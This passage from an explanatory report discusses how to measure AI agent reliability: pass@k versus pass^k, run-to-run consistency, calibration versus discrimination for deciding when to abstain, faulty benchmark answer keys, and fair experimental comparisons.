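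Suppose the extraction gets 80 of 100 records right, and a layer then withholds 15 wrong records and five right ones. The accuracy of the delivered records rises from 80% to 94%, but the user gets 75 right records instead of 80. InfoQ recommends improving the extraction before adding more checks, and replacing generated values with deterministic lookups. For the business report, this could mean taking the sales figures directly from the workbook instead of asking a model to copy them.

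Retries can still be useful despite the benchmark's results, since systems such as HEART and RubricRefine completed more tasks with them. But those systems could revise the work that was wrong, whereas a layer added after extraction may be unable to recover a value that the extraction missed.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures are useful when an agent attempts each task k times. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which every run does. If each run independently succeeds with probability p, then

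pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task on every independent attempt, pass@4 is 99.8% and pass^4 is 41%. But if it always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, both are 80%. A large gap between the two therefore means that many failures are due to chance, so retrying can fix them. With a check that never misjudges a result, allowing up to k fresh attempts raises the success rate to pass@k.

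Without such a check, the user depends on pass^k. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), measures this kind of reliability on 544 elementary questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The best five of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly in a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and closely related versions of a question.

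Ordinary simple questions would probably produce a smaller gap, because Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions on which at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. The questions involved no tools or long plans, so the figures are for the models, not for agents built on them.

Agents are inconsistent too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. If an agent succeeds on a share p̂ of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

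(2p̂ − 1)².

Five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so a developer has to read the score alongside accuracy. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even though accuracy rose.

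Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, but the results still varied between runs. They attribute this to causes such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. Other agents may therefore vary between runs at temperature zero, even though the rounds in the *VReAct* pilot were identical.

### Knowing which answers to withhold

A system has to tell its failures from its successes to decline selectively. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task and measured two properties of the ratings. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the success rate, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. Discrimination is the share of all possible pairs of a successful and a failed task in which the successful one has the higher rating.

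An agent can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't show which answers to withhold. Suppose it solves 80 of 100 tasks and rates its confidence at 80% on every one. Its calibration is perfect, but if it has to withhold 20 answers, it can only choose them at random. On average it will withhold 16 right answers and four wrong ones, and 20% of the answers it delivers will still be wrong. With perfect discrimination between right and wrong answers, it would withhold the 20 wrong ones and deliver the other 80.

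Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same evaluation, concludes that better calibration doesn't guarantee that an agent can identify its failures. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's confidence to decide when it should abstain on open-ended tasks like those in GAIA.

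Mistakes in a benchmark can make an agent look less well calibrated than it is. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Calibration was better on these tasks than on the full set, because a faulty answer key marks some confident, correct answers as wrong and so makes the agent look overconfident. It would also count those answers as silent errors. Sah and colleagues also used 50 airline tasks in their study of forced actions, so faulty tasks may have affected the success rates they reported.

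Unpredictable failures matter less when someone reviews the agent's work. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can still be useful because a programmer reviews its work, but Rabanser and colleagues consider the same failure rate unacceptable in an agent that works alone.

### A fair comparison

A comparison can favour a system with checks if that system uses more computation or is the only one allowed to decline. To make it fair, a researcher can give the unchecked agent the same token budget and let it spend the extra tokens on independent attempts. The agent can then answer when most attempts agree and abstain otherwise. The researcher should adjust both systems until they have the same yield, then compare their silent errors. Otherwise one system may look more accurate only because it declines more of the hard tasks.

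Changing one component at a time also helps. For the *VReAct* designs, this would mean testing the plain agent, then the agent with loop control only, with gates only, and with both, before adding a judge or a planner. The subtitle of *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* compares a 7-billion-parameter agent with gates to a directly prompted 32-billion-parameter model. That comparison is useful for choosing between the two systems, but measuring the effect of the gates requires running the smaller model without them.

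Every design should attempt the same large set of tasks. Running five questions twice shows how consistent a system is on those five, but reveals little about other questions. *VReAct* describes plans for a larger study with about 500 questions, three random seeds and three to five levels of model capability. Rewording the tasks would also be useful, since Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents coped well with technical faults but were sensitive to small changes in the instructions.

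Results from different papers are hard to compare. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* surveys how researchers test methods that call an unchanged model several times and combine the results. It found that the benchmarks and models vary widely, so a method with a larger reported gain may have had an easier test.

Rare silent errors take the most runs to measure. If a system makes no silent errors in n independent runs, its true rate of silent errors is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a silent error, and showing it is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

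Tests can be smaller if they concentrate on the inputs most likely to cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found that a small subset of inputs accounted for most failures on variations of school mathematics problems. Sampling those inputs more often reduced the number of model calls needed by a factor of up to 156. The paper also found that models with indistinguishable accuracy on standard benchmarks can have substantially different failure rates. A developer could test the report-writing agent this way by including many months with missing or revised sales figures, then weighting the results by how often such months really occur.
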